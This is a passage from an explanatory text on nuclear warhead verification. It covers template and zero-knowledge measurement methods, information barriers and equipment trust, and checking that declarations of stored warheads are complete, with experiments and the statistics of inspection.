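The weakness of any attribute test is that objects other than warheads can pass it. Many of the old plutonium cores stored at Pantex, for example, would presumably turn the light green. A host could put an old core in a warhead container, let the inspector confirm it as a warhead, and keep the real one.

A *template* system is meant to make this harder by comparing the item with a reference measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, instead of testing for general properties. The best-known example is the Trusted Radiation Identification System, which Sandia National Laboratories developed between 1999 and 2001. It is based on equipment that Pantex has used since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in closed containers.

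The Sandia system sorts gamma rays by energy into 16 bins and counts how many fall into each. Its template is the 16 counts from the reference item. The system measures each new item in the same way and checks whether its counts are close enough to the template. According to Yan and Glaser, it reliably distinguished several types of weapons and components in tests at Pantex.

Glaser and colleagues show how such a comparison works with a device of their own, which uses 12 bins. It stops after 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two or three minutes for the plutonium objects they measured, and then calculates

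χ² = Σ (Nᵢ − Tᵢ)² ÷ Tᵢ

where Nᵢ is the number of gamma rays in bin i, Tᵢ is the number in the template, and Σ means adding up the results for all 12 bins. A perfect match would give zero. Radiation is random, so even a genuine item usually gives about 11. The item fails if the total is above 30, which should happen to a genuine item only about once in a thousand measurements.

The test is quite sensitive. Suppose the template has 10,000 gamma rays in one bin. A new count of 10,100 adds 1 to the total, which is normal, but a count of 10,600 adds 36, so a 6 percent difference in that one bin is enough to fail the item.

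Glaser and colleagues measured a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball 100 times, and it passed every time with a good margin. But the template came from the same ball, so the experiment shows that the device rarely rejects a genuine item, not that it would catch a fake. Real warheads of one type also differ slightly in age and manufacture, which would force the two sides to set a looser threshold. At a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, inspecting 2,000 warheads from an honest host would still produce about two false alarms, so the sides would need a rule for repeating measurements before either accused the other of cheating.

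Passive gamma-ray templates are less useful for uranium warheads, whose radiation may be too weak to give a clear fingerprint. Oak Ridge National Laboratory developed a system that can fire neutrons at the object and record what comes back. In a blind test, it correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components. But it apparently had no information barrier when Yan and Glaser reviewed it, so an inspector could not have used it on a secret object.

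### The golden warhead

A template is worthless if the reference item is a fake, because the system would approve every matching fake and reject the real warheads. Specialists call the trusted reference item a "golden warhead". They usually propose that inspectors choose it at random from weapons in service.

The best place to choose a warhead is probably a missile that is ready for launch, because a state that relies on its missiles to deter an attack has a strong reason to put real warheads on them. The inspector would name a missile at short notice, watch the crew remove a warhead, and keep it in sight or under seal until the measurement.

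Choosing several warheads makes this check much stronger. Suppose one in ten of the deployed warheads of one type were fakes, and the inspectors picked five at random. The chance that all five were fakes would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the five included both real and fake warheads, they would not all match, and the inspectors would know something was wrong. To cheat reliably, the host would have to put fakes on most of its missiles, which would weaken its own forces more than the treaty would.

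This reasoning works less well for the warheads that treaties have never counted. Many stored warheads are the same types as deployed ones, so a template from a missile would cover them. But Russia keeps nearly all its nonstrategic warheads in storage, and some retired types may no longer be on any missile. An inspector who picked one of these at random from a bunker would have no similar reason to believe it was real, because the host does not need that particular object to be ready to fire. Checking that the objects in the bunker matched each other would not prove they were real, since identical fakes would also match.

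### Attributes and templates compared

| | Attributes | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| A fake that could pass | Any object above the thresholds, such as a spare plutonium core | An object with nearly the same radiation as the reference |
| What a pass reveals | Which side of each threshold the item is on | That the item is of the same type as the reference |
| Secrets kept between inspections | None | The reference measurement, or the reference warhead |
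| What both sides must accept first | The thresholds | The golden warhead |

Yan and Glaser report that most specialists consider templates harder to fool. A fake would have to reproduce the radiation in every energy bin, including the effects of all the layers around the plutonium. A host might arrange other materials to give similar counts, but that is much more work than putting a spare core in a box.

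Templates and attributes are more evenly matched on secrecy. An attribute system can erase everything after each measurement, whereas a template has to be kept for years and guarded against theft by the inspector and alteration by the host. This is partly why American and Russian research turned toward attributes in the 1990s. But the attribute systems described above mostly depend on very precise detectors, and a spy could learn a great deal from their raw data. Templates can work with cruder detectors, so less would get out if the barrier failed.

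For a large stockpile with many warheads of each type, templates look like the better choice if a golden warhead is available. Without one, an inspector who had to choose a reference item from a bunker could at least run an attribute test on it first, which would rule out the crudest fakes.

### Who touched it last

Both kinds of system need a device that the host and the inspector both trust, but each side needs a different assurance. The host needs *equipment certification*, which is assurance that the device will not leak secrets. A hidden transmitter is the obvious danger, but small changes in power use or measurement time might also carry information. The inspector needs *equipment authentication*, which is assurance that the device reports accurately and has no hidden switch that makes it show a green light for a fake warhead.

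Either side could check the device by taking it apart in private, but the other side would then have to trust that it came back unaltered. The host may suspect that the inspector has added a transmitter, and the inspector may suspect that the host has added a switch. In practice, nuclear-armed states have tended to insist on making any equipment that goes near their warheads, so the inspector has to watch a machine that the host controls, much as the men in the Oak Ridge laboratory did in 1967.

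Secrecy also prevents inspectors from checking the device after the inspection. Once it has measured a real warhead, its memory may contain traces of the design, so the host will not let inspectors take it away. The British and Norwegian engineers divided their device into modules and planned to let inspectors take away every module except the one that processed the data. Keeping that module made sense for the host, but it is also where a cheat would probably hide the switch.

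Joint design is one partial remedy. If both sides have agreed on every part and every line of software, each knows what should be in the box, but the box in the room may still not match the agreed design. Hoibraten (2011), in a presentation on the British and Norwegian project, noted that a barrier is "only as good as the level of trust placed in it".

Random selection deals with that question more directly. The experts in the Trilateral Initiative preferred to have the host make several copies of the device. The IAEA would take some away to examine and would seal the others. For example, if the host delivered ten copies, the inspectors could pick one to use and take the other nine home.

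- If the host has rigged all ten, the inspectors will find nine rigged devices in their laboratory.
- If it has rigged two, at least one of them will end up there.
- If it has rigged only one, the inspectors have a one-in-ten chance of picking that one to use. Otherwise, it goes to the laboratory with the rest.

The host's best chance of cheating without being caught is therefore 10 percent. Since the host made all ten copies, it also has less reason to fear a hidden transmitter. This approach is probably the most practical answer proposed so far, and American engineers used the same idea in a system they built between 2005 and 2008. They chose parts at random and bought them "blind", presumably meaning that the seller did not know what they were for.

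The calculation holds only if inspectors can recognise a rigged device when they take it apart, which is doubtful with modern electronics. A current processor can have billions of transistors, and a hidden switch might need only a few hundred of them. If every copy contained the same well-hidden switch, the inspectors could examine all nine without finding it.

### A processor from 1975

Researchers at Princeton have tried to make the device simple enough to examine. They built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1975 processor that has only a few thousand transistors and ran early home computers such as the Apple II. Part of the argument in *Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser 2018) is that nobody in the 1970s expected the chip to measure warheads, so nobody had a reason to build in a secret switch to interfere with such measurements.

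The Princeton device also stores its template on a punched card instead of in electronic memory. The card has room for 512 holes, and their pattern records the 12 secret counts. The host keeps the card, but the inspector needs to know that the host will not replace it between inspections. Glaser and colleagues solve this with a *hash*, a mathematical function that turns the pattern into a string of 128 characters. Changing a single hole would produce a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the holes.

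The inspector writes down the string when the two sides first test the card on the golden warhead. At each later inspection, the device reads the card and displays the string again, and the inspector checks that it matches. An inspector might try to guess the secret by calculating the strings for thousands of likely templates, so the host fills 208 of the 512 positions with arbitrary data to make guessing infeasible.

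The host can also reveal part of the template by laying a mask with holes over the card. One mask shows only that the counts in certain bins are below an upper limit. Another reveals a single bin, in which nearly all the gamma rays come from a harmless source used to calibrate the detector. Both sides know roughly what the count in that bin should be, so it gives the inspector some evidence that the measurement was real. A government that became more comfortable with inspections could later switch to a mask with more holes without making a new card.

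These solutions make it much harder to tamper with the template. They do less to prove that the machine works as claimed, because a rigged computer could display the correct string and then turn on the green light regardless. Inspectors would also have to confirm that an old-looking chip was not a modern copy in the same black case, and check the detector and its power supply. Even so, they would have a realistic chance of finding a hidden switch in a device with a few thousand transistors, which they would not have with a modern laptop.

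No government has yet accepted any of these systems for a treaty. In 2020 Glaser and colleagues wrote that nobody had successfully authenticated an information barrier. Göttsche and Glaser add that nobody had demonstrated a system on real nuclear weapons, with international inspectors present, that satisfied both the host and the inspector. Part of the reason is surely political, since no treaty has required such a system. But thirty years of work had also shown how hard it is to trust a computer that holds secret data and must not reveal it. Some of the Princeton researchers have therefore tried to design a measurement that never records the secret data.

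## Comparing warheads with zero-knowledge measurements

Suppose Alice has two small bags of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number, without revealing the number. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) describes how she could do it. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. She pours the same large number of marbles into both buckets of a pair, choosing a new random number for each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts those too. If he finds 8,412 marbles in both, he can be fairly sure that the bags held the same number. He can't tell whether that number was 20 or 50, because he never saw how many marbles the two buckets held before. Alice could cheat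 by rigging one pair, but there is only a one-in-ten chance that Bob would leave that pair for the bags.

This is a *zero-knowledge protocol*, a procedure that proves a statement true while revealing nothing beyond its truth. The computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced such proofs for mathematical statements in the 1980s. Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston at Princeton, with Boaz Barak, then at Microsoft, wanted to develop one for warheads. Their method proves that one object matches another, so it needs a golden warhead, as template systems do. It does not need an information barrier, because the inspector can see the final result in full.

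### Detectors that start part full

The method uses a beam of fast neutrons, which can pass through a whole warhead. Detectors on the far side count how many get through at each point. Those counts alone would form an image like an X-ray, which the host could not let an inspector see. The host therefore preloads each detector with some counts, so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total.

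This requires a detector that adds up the results of two exposures. A bubble detector is a tube of gel containing thousands of tiny droplets that remain liquid above their normal boiling point. A neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, which stays in the gel. Bubbles from the two exposures look the same, and the tube contains no electronics that either side could tamper with.

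Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2013), in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, set out the procedure roughly as follows:

1. The inspector picks a reference warhead, preferably from a deployed missile. Both sides bring it and the item to be tested to the measuring site in sealed containers.
2. They agree on a maximum count, which is what a detector would record with nothing in the beam.
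3. The inspector announces the angle from which she wants to measure and the detector positions.
4. The host knows the design, so he can calculate how many neutrons will reach each position. In private, he preloads two sets of detectors with the missing bubbles and covers them.
5. The inspector decides which set goes behind the reference and which goes behind the test item.
6. After both exposures, the two sides uncover the detectors and count the bubbles.

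For each detector, the host chooses the preload so that

N_pre + N_exp = N_max

where N_pre is the preload, N_exp is the number of counts he expects through a genuine warhead, and N_max is the agreed maximum.

Neutrons arrive at random, so a real total will not be exactly N_max. These counts follow the *Poisson distribution*, in which the typical spread is the square root of the average. For a maximum of 1,000, the spread is about 32. The host has to make the preload with neutrons too, so that it varies in the same way. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, so the total has an average of 1,000 and a spread of about 32 whether the warhead contributed 800 bubbles or 300.

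The preload has to be random to keep the measurement secret. If the host put in exactly 700 bubbles, only the 300 from the measurement would vary, and the totals would have a spread of about 17. The average would still be 1,000, but an inspector who saw enough totals could square the spread to recover the secret 300.

### Nine detectors, two objects

The table shows an invented example with nine detectors in a three-by-three grid and leaves out the random variation. The genuine item has a dense core that stops most of the neutrons heading for the centre. The fake has a lighter metal in place of the core.

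| Row | Through genuine item | Preload | Total, genuine item | Through fake | Total, fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 800 / 600 / 800 | 200 / 400 / 200 | 1000 / 1000 / 1000 | 800 / 650 / 800 | 1000 / 1050 / 1000 |
| Middle | 600 / 300 / 600 | 400 / 700 / 400 | 1000 / 1000 / 1000 | 650 / 450 / 650 | 1050 / 1150 / 1050 |
| Bottom | 800 / 600 / 800 | 200 / 400 / 200 | 1000 / 1000 / 1000 | 800 / 650 / 800 | 1000 / 1050 / 1000 |

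The genuine item gives the same result as an empty beam. Behind the fake, the centre detector has 150 more bubbles than expected, nearly five times the normal spread, which should happen by chance less than once in 100,000 measurements. A single total of 1,050 would not be suspicious. The method fully protects the host's secrets only if the host is honest, because a fake gives the inspector a faint picture of how it differs from a real warhead.

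A dishonest host could make a preload for the fake, with 550 bubbles in the centre instead of 700, so that the fake would reach 1,000 everywhere. But the reference warhead still needs the original preload, so the host has to bring one set of each kind and hope that the inspector assigns each to the matching warhead. If she swaps them, the centre detector shows 1,150 behind the fake and 850 behind the reference. The host has a one-half chance of escaping detection in one round and a (1/2)ⁿ chance over n rounds. That is about 3 percent after five rounds and 0.1 percent after ten, provided the host makes new preloads each time and every mismatch shows up. The 2013 plan is stricter because the inspector assigns each pair of detectors separately, so the host would need the right assignment at every position where the fake differs.

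Running ten rounds on every warhead would take a long time, so *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015) suggests testing a whole batch at once. With 25 items and one reference, the host prepares 26 preloads and the inspector assigns them at random. If one item is a fake, the preload made to hide it has a 1-in-26 chance of being assigned to it, so the host gets caught 96 percent of the time.

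The host's odds of escaping detection are the same if all 25 items are fakes, because the one honest preload must then land on the reference. With two fakes, the odds fall to 1 in 325. A host willing to accept a 96 percent risk of being caught would therefore do best to fake the whole batch, which makes the 4 percent chance of success less reassuring than it sounds. A second round would cut that chance to about 0.15 percent.

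### Cubes under a hood

In a simulation for the 2013 paper, Glaser and his co-authors replaced the tungsten in a test object with lead. With 60 to 65 detectors, the method missed the swap less than 1 percent of the time, if the two sides accepted that 5 percent of genuine items would fail the first test and need a second.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then tried it with real neutrons at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, 2016). Their generator produced about 100 million neutrons a second. A row of seven bubble detectors was 110 centimetres away, behind an aluminium hood that hid the test object. A pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes stood in for the reference warhead.

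A four-minute exposure with nothing in the way produced about 120 bubbles in each detector. The team counted the bubbles in photographs, and if there had been many more, they would have hidden one another. The team therefore repeated each measurement ten times and added the results, for a maximum of 1,191. They scored each object by how much its seven totals differed from 1,191, and expected a genuine item to score about 7.

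| Object under the hood | Score | Chance that a genuine item would score as high |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Pattern reversed left to right | 453 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube added | 133 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 18 | 1.3% |

The fake in the last result would have passed at the one-in-a-thousand threshold that the Princeton punched-card device uses. Philippe and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences of this size.

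The experiment used one viewing angle, one neutron energy, and no uranium or plutonium. All the preloads matched the reference, so the experiment tested the measurement but not the inspector's random choice. Errors in the team's measurements of the reference and the detectors made the totals vary more than they would have in a perfect system. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that the error in the reference measurement could leak information over many inspections, though the host can reduce this error by measuring for longer beforehand.

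### Telling isotopes apart

The Princeton method has trouble telling isotopes of uranium or plutonium apart, because fast neutrons pass through them in almost the same way. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2017) points out that a host might therefore replace a core of weapon plutonium with depleted uranium, or with plutonium from power-reactor fuel, without being detected. The Princeton researchers have proposed also measuring at lower neutron energies and placing extra detectors to the side to catch neutrons from splitting nuclei.

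In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed a method based on a warhead's isotopes. It uses *nuclear resonance fluorescence*, in which a nucleus absorbs a gamma ray of exactly the right energy and then gives one off. The right energies are different for each isotope.

In the MIT method, a beam of gamma rays passes through the warhead and then hits a foil containing some of the same isotopes. Uranium-238 in the warhead, for example, removes gamma rays at the energies that uranium-238 in the foil would absorb, so the foil gives off fewer. Detectors watch only the foil. In simplified form, the rate they record is

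R = B × e^(−kD) × f(X)

where B is the strength of the beam, D is the thickness of the isotope in the warhead, k is how strongly the isotope absorbs, and f(X) is the response of a foil of thickness X. The host keeps X secret. A low rate could mean a thick warhead with an ordinary foil or a thin warhead with a weak one, so the inspector can't work out D. But if she measures two objects with the same foil and gets the same rate, they contain the same amount of the isotope along that line.

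R. Scott Kemp called this "the first unspoofable warhead verification system", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*. The experiment that followed supports a weaker claim.

In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018) used plates of depleted uranium between blocks of plastic to represent the genuine warhead. For the fakes, they replaced some or all of the uranium with lead of the same weight per unit area. Measuring each object took about an hour. The table gives the difference from the genuine object in *sigmas*, or multiples of the measurement's uncertainty.

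| Object | Difference |
|---|---|
| The genuine object again, a day later | 1.7 sigma |
| Thin plates, all lead (two runs) | 7.9 and 9.8 sigma |
| Double-thickness plates, all lead | 10.7 sigma |
| Double-thickness plates, half lead | 4.6 sigma |

With an alarm set at 3 sigma, the method would have caught every fake and passed the genuine object. An ordinary radiograph would probably have missed the lead, because the rest of the gamma-ray data differed by only a few percent.

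Real warheads would be much harder to measure than the plates because they are several times thicker, and uranium-235 and plutonium-239 give weaker signals than uranium-238. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that the same equipment would need about four weeks to check an enriched-uranium core inside a uranium tamper, and about a year and a half to check a plutonium core inside one. With a beam 200 times stronger and 30 detectors instead of three, they estimate that the uranium core would take 15 to 20 minutes and the plutonium core about five hours, in a facility costing around $5 million. Those times are for one viewing angle, and a careful inspector would want several.

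Vavrek and colleagues also say that the method is not zero-knowledge. The inspector sees the masked data, including several signals from each isotope, and each signal gives her another equation. With enough equations, she might be able to solve for both the foil and the warhead. They propose putting extra plates of unknown thickness in the beam, so that she could at best work out the warhead and plates together. They left the plates out of the experiment to get a stronger signal.

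### Slow neutrons and a dismantled warhead

Slow neutrons can also distinguish isotopes. In the range of a few electronvolts, each isotope of uranium and plutonium strongly absorbs neutrons of certain energies and lets most others through. A detector can tell the energies apart by timing, because lower-energy neutrons are slower and arrive later.

Hecla and Danagoulian simulated a close variant of the Princeton idea. The host builds a mask that is thicker where the plutonium core is thinner, so every neutron crosses the same total amount of material, as it would in a flat plate.

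In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) tested a simpler arrangement, with one detector and a secret filter in place of the shaped mask. Molybdenum and tungsten stood in for two isotopes of plutonium. In about five minutes per object, they detected fakes with the wrong proportions of the two metals. They also built a box that looked identical to the reference cylinder from the front. It passed from that angle but failed when they turned it 45 and 90 degrees. The host needs a new filter for each angle; otherwise, the inspector could combine the results to learn what the filter hides.

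However, slow neutrons hardly get through high explosive. Engel and Danagoulian estimate that the explosive in one Soviet design would weaken the beam about a thousandfold, so they assume that technicians have already removed the plutonium core. The method therefore suits a treaty on dismantling warheads, but it is much less useful for checking stored warheads that the owner means to keep, because nobody would take hundreds of them apart just to have them counted.

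### CONFIDANTE

Sandia National Laboratories tried to remove the secret preload with a system called CONFIDANTE, which places two objects on opposite sides of a single neutron detector surrounded by a rotating cylinder. The pattern of openings on one half of the cylinder is the reverse of the pattern on the other. When the cylinder lets through neutrons from part of one object, it blocks them from the same part of the other, so two identical objects give a steady count. If the objects differ, the count rises and falls as the cylinder turns.

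With CONFIDANTE, the inspector can watch the data live and may be able to run the measurement. Peter Marleau, who led the work, says in R&D World's *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (2017) that the Princeton method denies inspectors access to too much of the equipment. His team tested CONFIDANTE at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The count was steady for two identical half-spheres of plutonium dioxide but not for two different objects.

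That test used actual plutonium, unlike the Princeton and MIT experiments described so far. But it relied on neutrons from the objects themselves, and highly enriched uranium gives off very few. Vavrek and colleagues also noted that Sandia had not shown its method could catch a fake made from another neutron source of similar shape and strength.

### What the reviewers at Sandia thought

Before building CONFIDANTE, Marleau helped review the Princeton method. On 3 September 2014, specialists in cryptography, radiation detection and arms control spent the day discussing it at Sandia. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) records their conclusions.

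Their most serious objection is that the Princeton method keeps no record of the measurement, so the golden warhead itself has to be present at every inspection and under watch in between. With an ordinary template system, the two sides can lock up a record and return the warhead. The Princeton method would also need a separate golden warhead for each type of warhead.

Glaser and colleagues answer that inspectors might rarely need to measure the reference, because the possibility of a measurement would itself discourage cheating. Somebody would still have to guard the reference, a live nuclear weapon, for as long as the treaty lasts. The panel wondered whether a protocol could compare an item with a reference that inspectors had checked years earlier, but did not know of any protocol that could.

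The reviewers also thought the comparison with cryptography "breaks down quickly". In a mathematical proof of this kind, a wrong answer shows that the other person is bluffing, and computers can repeat the exchange many times in a few seconds. A neutron measurement may take tens of minutes to hours, and it can fail an honest host by bad luck or pass a dishonest one. A host might even fail on purpose, to keep rivals guessing about its arsenal. Philippe, Barak and Glaser's batch testing saves much of the time. Their definition of *statistical zero-knowledge* also allows for small differences between real objects, as long as the results from genuine ones are statistically indistinguishable.

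Leaks are harder to dismiss. If the host places a warhead slightly out of line, its edges show up as too many bubbles on one side and too few on the other. An error in the neutron dose also leaks information. Suppose the source in the nine-detector example emits 1 percent too few neutrons. A corner detector loses 8 of its 800 counts and ends at 992, while the centre loses 3 of its 300 and ends at 997. Nobody could see that difference in one measurement. But if the same error recurred, an inspector who kept the records could detect the difference with reasonable confidence after about 700 measurements, which is not many for an arsenal of thousands. If the source failed to switch on at all, the whole preload would be exposed.

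Glaser and colleagues had already suggested that the host shuffle the detectors before anyone reads their totals. The inspector could still see that some totals were wrong, but not where they came from. The panel liked this idea but was unsure whether the spread of the totals might still reveal information. It also considered letting the host look at the results first and withhold any that had gone wrong. That would protect the host from accidents, but also let a cheating host hide the evidence.

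Despite these objections, the reviewers thought the inspector's late choice was useful with any kind of detector, because it gives her some control over a measurement that the host otherwise runs.

### How much does an inspector learn?

"Zero-knowledge" describes an ideal, so a government would want to know how far a real system falls short of it. Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, propose a measure. For a single warhead, it is

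learning = log₂(p_after ÷ p_before)

where p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the inspector gives to the true answer before and after the measurement. Suppose she thinks eight values for the mass of a core are equally likely, so the true one has a probability of 1/8. If a measurement raises that to 1/2, she has learned log₂(4), or 2 bits. If it misleads her and the probability falls to 1/16, she has learned minus 1 bit. The usual measure of information would count her as better informed whenever she became more certain, even of a wrong answer.

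Macdonald and Kemp then average over many measurements and all the warheads of a type, and split the result into two parts. *Natural learning* depends on how the data vary with real differences between those warheads, and the owner can calculate it without knowing anything about the inspector. *Corrective learning* depends on how wrong the inspector's expectations were. She usually learns less from each further measurement of the same warhead, but the total can keep growing.

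The leak is at least as large as natural learning, but it can be much larger. If all warheads of a type were exactly alike, natural learning would be zero even if the inspector discovered the mass of the core to the gram, because that discovery would count entirely as corrective learning. The owner can therefore calculate only part of the leak and may have to guess the part that matters most. In an ideal Princeton measurement, both kinds of learning are zero, because the totals follow the same distribution for every genuine design and the inspector knows that distribution in advance.

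### Five hundred parts on a board

The most recent experiment uses slow neutrons again and is designed to limit how much data the inspector can see. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, worry that earlier versions recorded too much detail for anyone to prove the data held no secrets. They built a circuit from about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, with no software or digital processor. Each part is large enough to X-ray or cut open, and only 15 carry the full signal from the detector.

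The circuit counts neutrons only if they arrive within an agreed period after each pulse from the source. Between 54 and 58 microseconds, it counts neutrons with an energy at which uranium-235 absorbs them strongly. Between 95 and 105 microseconds, it counts neutrons that neither uranium-235 nor uranium-238 affects strongly. The inspector reads the two counts from a row of lights and divides the first by the second. More uranium-235 lowers this ratio. A fake that blocked neutrons of every energy would lower both counts, so it would not give the right ratio.

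At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the team compared highly enriched uranium with depleted uranium. A sheet of partly enriched uranium in the beam served as the secret mask. The ratio was 0.372 for the highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted uranium, a difference of 6 sigma. Two measurements of the highly enriched uranium on different days agreed closely.

The comparison was easy because the two materials are at opposite ends of the range and both were thin, flat plates. The neutron generator's output varied by more than 15 percent on one day, and the team left the unstable data out of the main result. They have not tried the circuit on plutonium or on a fake with the wrong shape. Inspectors would also have to check the detector, its power supply and the neutron generator, any of which could hide a switch.

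Even so, the circuit makes the equipment easier to trust. The Princeton punched-card device uses a 1975 processor, which is simple by modern standards but still runs a program that somebody has to check. The new circuit has no program, though measuring a different isotope requires adjusting the hardware by hand.

Interest in these methods appears to extend beyond the United States and its allies. Kowitt and colleagues cite work published in 2025 by the China Institute of Atomic Energy that combines a zero-knowledge protocol with deep learning, although the deep learning would bring back complicated software.

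An inspector with any of these machines could use it only on the objects the host brought to her, and would still have to find out whether there were others.

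## Knowing that every warhead has been declared

Suppose Russia gave the United States a list of 2,000 stored warheads, and inspectors tested every one with equipment both sides trusted. Even if all 2,000 turned out to be real, the inspectors would not know whether Russia had another 300 in a building it had never mentioned. *Completeness* means that a declaration lists everything it should.

### Fifty-nine checks

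Inspectors can be fairly sure that a list is accurate without testing everything on it. If a share F of the items is false and they pick n items at random, the chance of picking at least one false item is

P = 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

This assumes that the list has far more than n items and that a false item always fails the test. If 5 percent of the items are false, the chance that 59 random picks all miss them is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5 percent. So 59 checks would expose the false declaration about 95 percent of the time, whether the list had 2,000 items or 20,000.

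The 90 percent column below comes from the National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), a study for the US National Academies. The 95 percent column uses the same formula.

| Share of items that are false | Checks for a 90% chance of finding one | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |

For a warhead that is not on the list, the chance is zero after 59 checks and still zero after 2,000. The National Research Council also has a formula for how much a clean set of inspections should reassure an inspector:

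C_after = C_before ÷ [1 − P × (1 − C_before)]

Here C_before is how likely she thought it was that the host was honest, and P is the chance that the inspections would have exposed cheating. If both are 90 percent, a clean result should leave her about 99 percent sure that the host is honest. But P is zero for warheads left off the list, so C_after equals C_before and she learns nothing about those warheads from a clean result.

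Inspectors are more likely to find undeclared warheads if they choose places to check instead of individual items. In one of the council's examples, a country declares 500 bunkers with ten warheads in each but has secretly doubled the number in 100 of them. Inspectors who open ten bunkers at random have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one with extra warheads. Hiding extra warheads in a declared bunker is therefore risky, and a country that wanted to cheat would be wiser to put them somewhere else.

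### Declaring early and revealing later

A government could declare only its total number of warheads, or it could break the total down by type or by site. The most detailed declaration would list the serial number, type, status and location of every warhead. Such a list would be much harder to fake than a total, because it would have to agree with decades of factory and shipping records. But governments consider such lists far too sensitive to hand over.

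The council's way around this is to exchange the list in a form that the other side can't yet read. It uses a hash, the kind of function that protects the Princeton punched card. The host writes a record for each warhead, such as "serial number 4127, bunker 16, in reserve", and adds a long string of random characters so that the other side can't guess the record. The host then hands over only the hash of the record.

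Later the inspector picks one of the hashes and asks for the record behind it. She recalculates the hash, checks that it matches, and looks for the warhead in bunker 16, where the record says it is stored. The host can't substitute a more convenient record, because its hash would be different. After a few dozen such checks, she can have a good deal of confidence in the list, even though she hasn't read most of it.

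Handing over hashes early helps with completeness mainly because the state must decide on any warheads to leave out before it knows what satellites, defectors or later inspections will reveal. If an extra warhead turns up ten years later and matches none of the hashes, the state can't pretend it was on the list all along.

The council also suggests that a cautious state could add dummy records to the list to hide its total number of warheads. That might make a first exchange easier to accept, but the other side couldn't use the list to check compliance with a limit until it knew which records were dummies.

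### Tags, seals and bunker doors

Once a state has declared the contents of each bunker, inspectors can visit. In the council's outline, the host first stops all movement at the depot. The inspectors choose a bunker, match each warhead in it to a record, and test any other suspicious container to confirm it does not hold a warhead. They would also want to look in supposedly empty bunkers, where there is more opportunity to cheat.

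A tag is a label that is very hard to copy or move to another object. If every declared warhead had one, a single untagged warhead anywhere in the country would be evidence of a violation. Without tags, the host could say that it had moved a declared warhead there last week and hadn't updated the list. Tags would not help inspectors find a hidden warhead, however.

Seals and sensors would monitor the warheads between visits. In a prototype from Los Alamos National Laboratory, each warhead container sits under a blanket fitted with magnets and a radio tag. A camera records the bunker, and another sensor measures the magnetic field, which changes if anyone moves a blanket. A computer sends either an alarm or an "all ok".

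Inspectors could also monitor the depot's gates, as they once did at the Votkinsk missile plant. This would be harder with warheads because they are much smaller than missiles and could fit in many more vehicles.

With equipment like this, inspectors could follow warheads from depot to depot and eventually to the dismantling plant. This tracking would stop declared warheads from disappearing, but it would cover only the warheads the host chose to declare.

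### Sites that should be empty

Inspectors can also check that a place has no warheads in it. *Evidence of absence*, a 2018 study by Podvig, Snyder and Wan for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, argues that this is far easier than checking warheads that are present. A bunker declared empty should contain no secret design to protect, so inspectors need no information barrier and can use detectors that no host would allow near a real weapon.

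The proposal adapts New START's neutron-detector test. It could apply to a single bunker, a whole base or all the bases in a region. A state could start with sites it has already closed.

The Soviet Union withdrew its nuclear weapons from Eastern Europe, Russia withdrew them from the other former Soviet republics, and the United States withdrew its own from South Korea. Podvig and colleagues point out that nobody fully and directly verified any of these removals. Other governments inferred that the weapons were gone from the departure of the missiles or from circumstantial evidence.

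In 2023 the institute rehearsed an absence inspection at a former military site in Menzingen, Switzerland. Switzerland has no nuclear weapons, so the exercise could test the procedure but not whether a nuclear-armed state would open its own bunkers.

Absence inspections would make cheating less convenient by ruling out the buildings best suited to storing warheads. They would also give the inspecting side a baseline, so that new fences or traffic at a closed depot would be grounds for suspicion. But inspectors can only confirm the absence of warheads at places they know to visit.

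### A warehouse with no fence

The National Research Council expects a cheating country to avoid storing warheads in anything that looks like a depot. A building the size of a house could hold hundreds of warheads, and a warehouse on an industrial estate would attract little attention. The country could move the warheads in ordinary vans without an escort. The store would lack the fences and guard posts that reveal a normal depot in satellite images, and the council thinks satellites and other remote sensors would probably not find it.

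Secret production is much easier to detect than hidden warheads. A reactor that made 80 kilograms of plutonium a year would give off as much heat as a small city, which satellites could see. Even a small clandestine weapons programme would need several hundred people. The council found that American intelligence had noticed every known foreign programme well before it produced a weapon. That record gives little assurance that existing warheads could be found.

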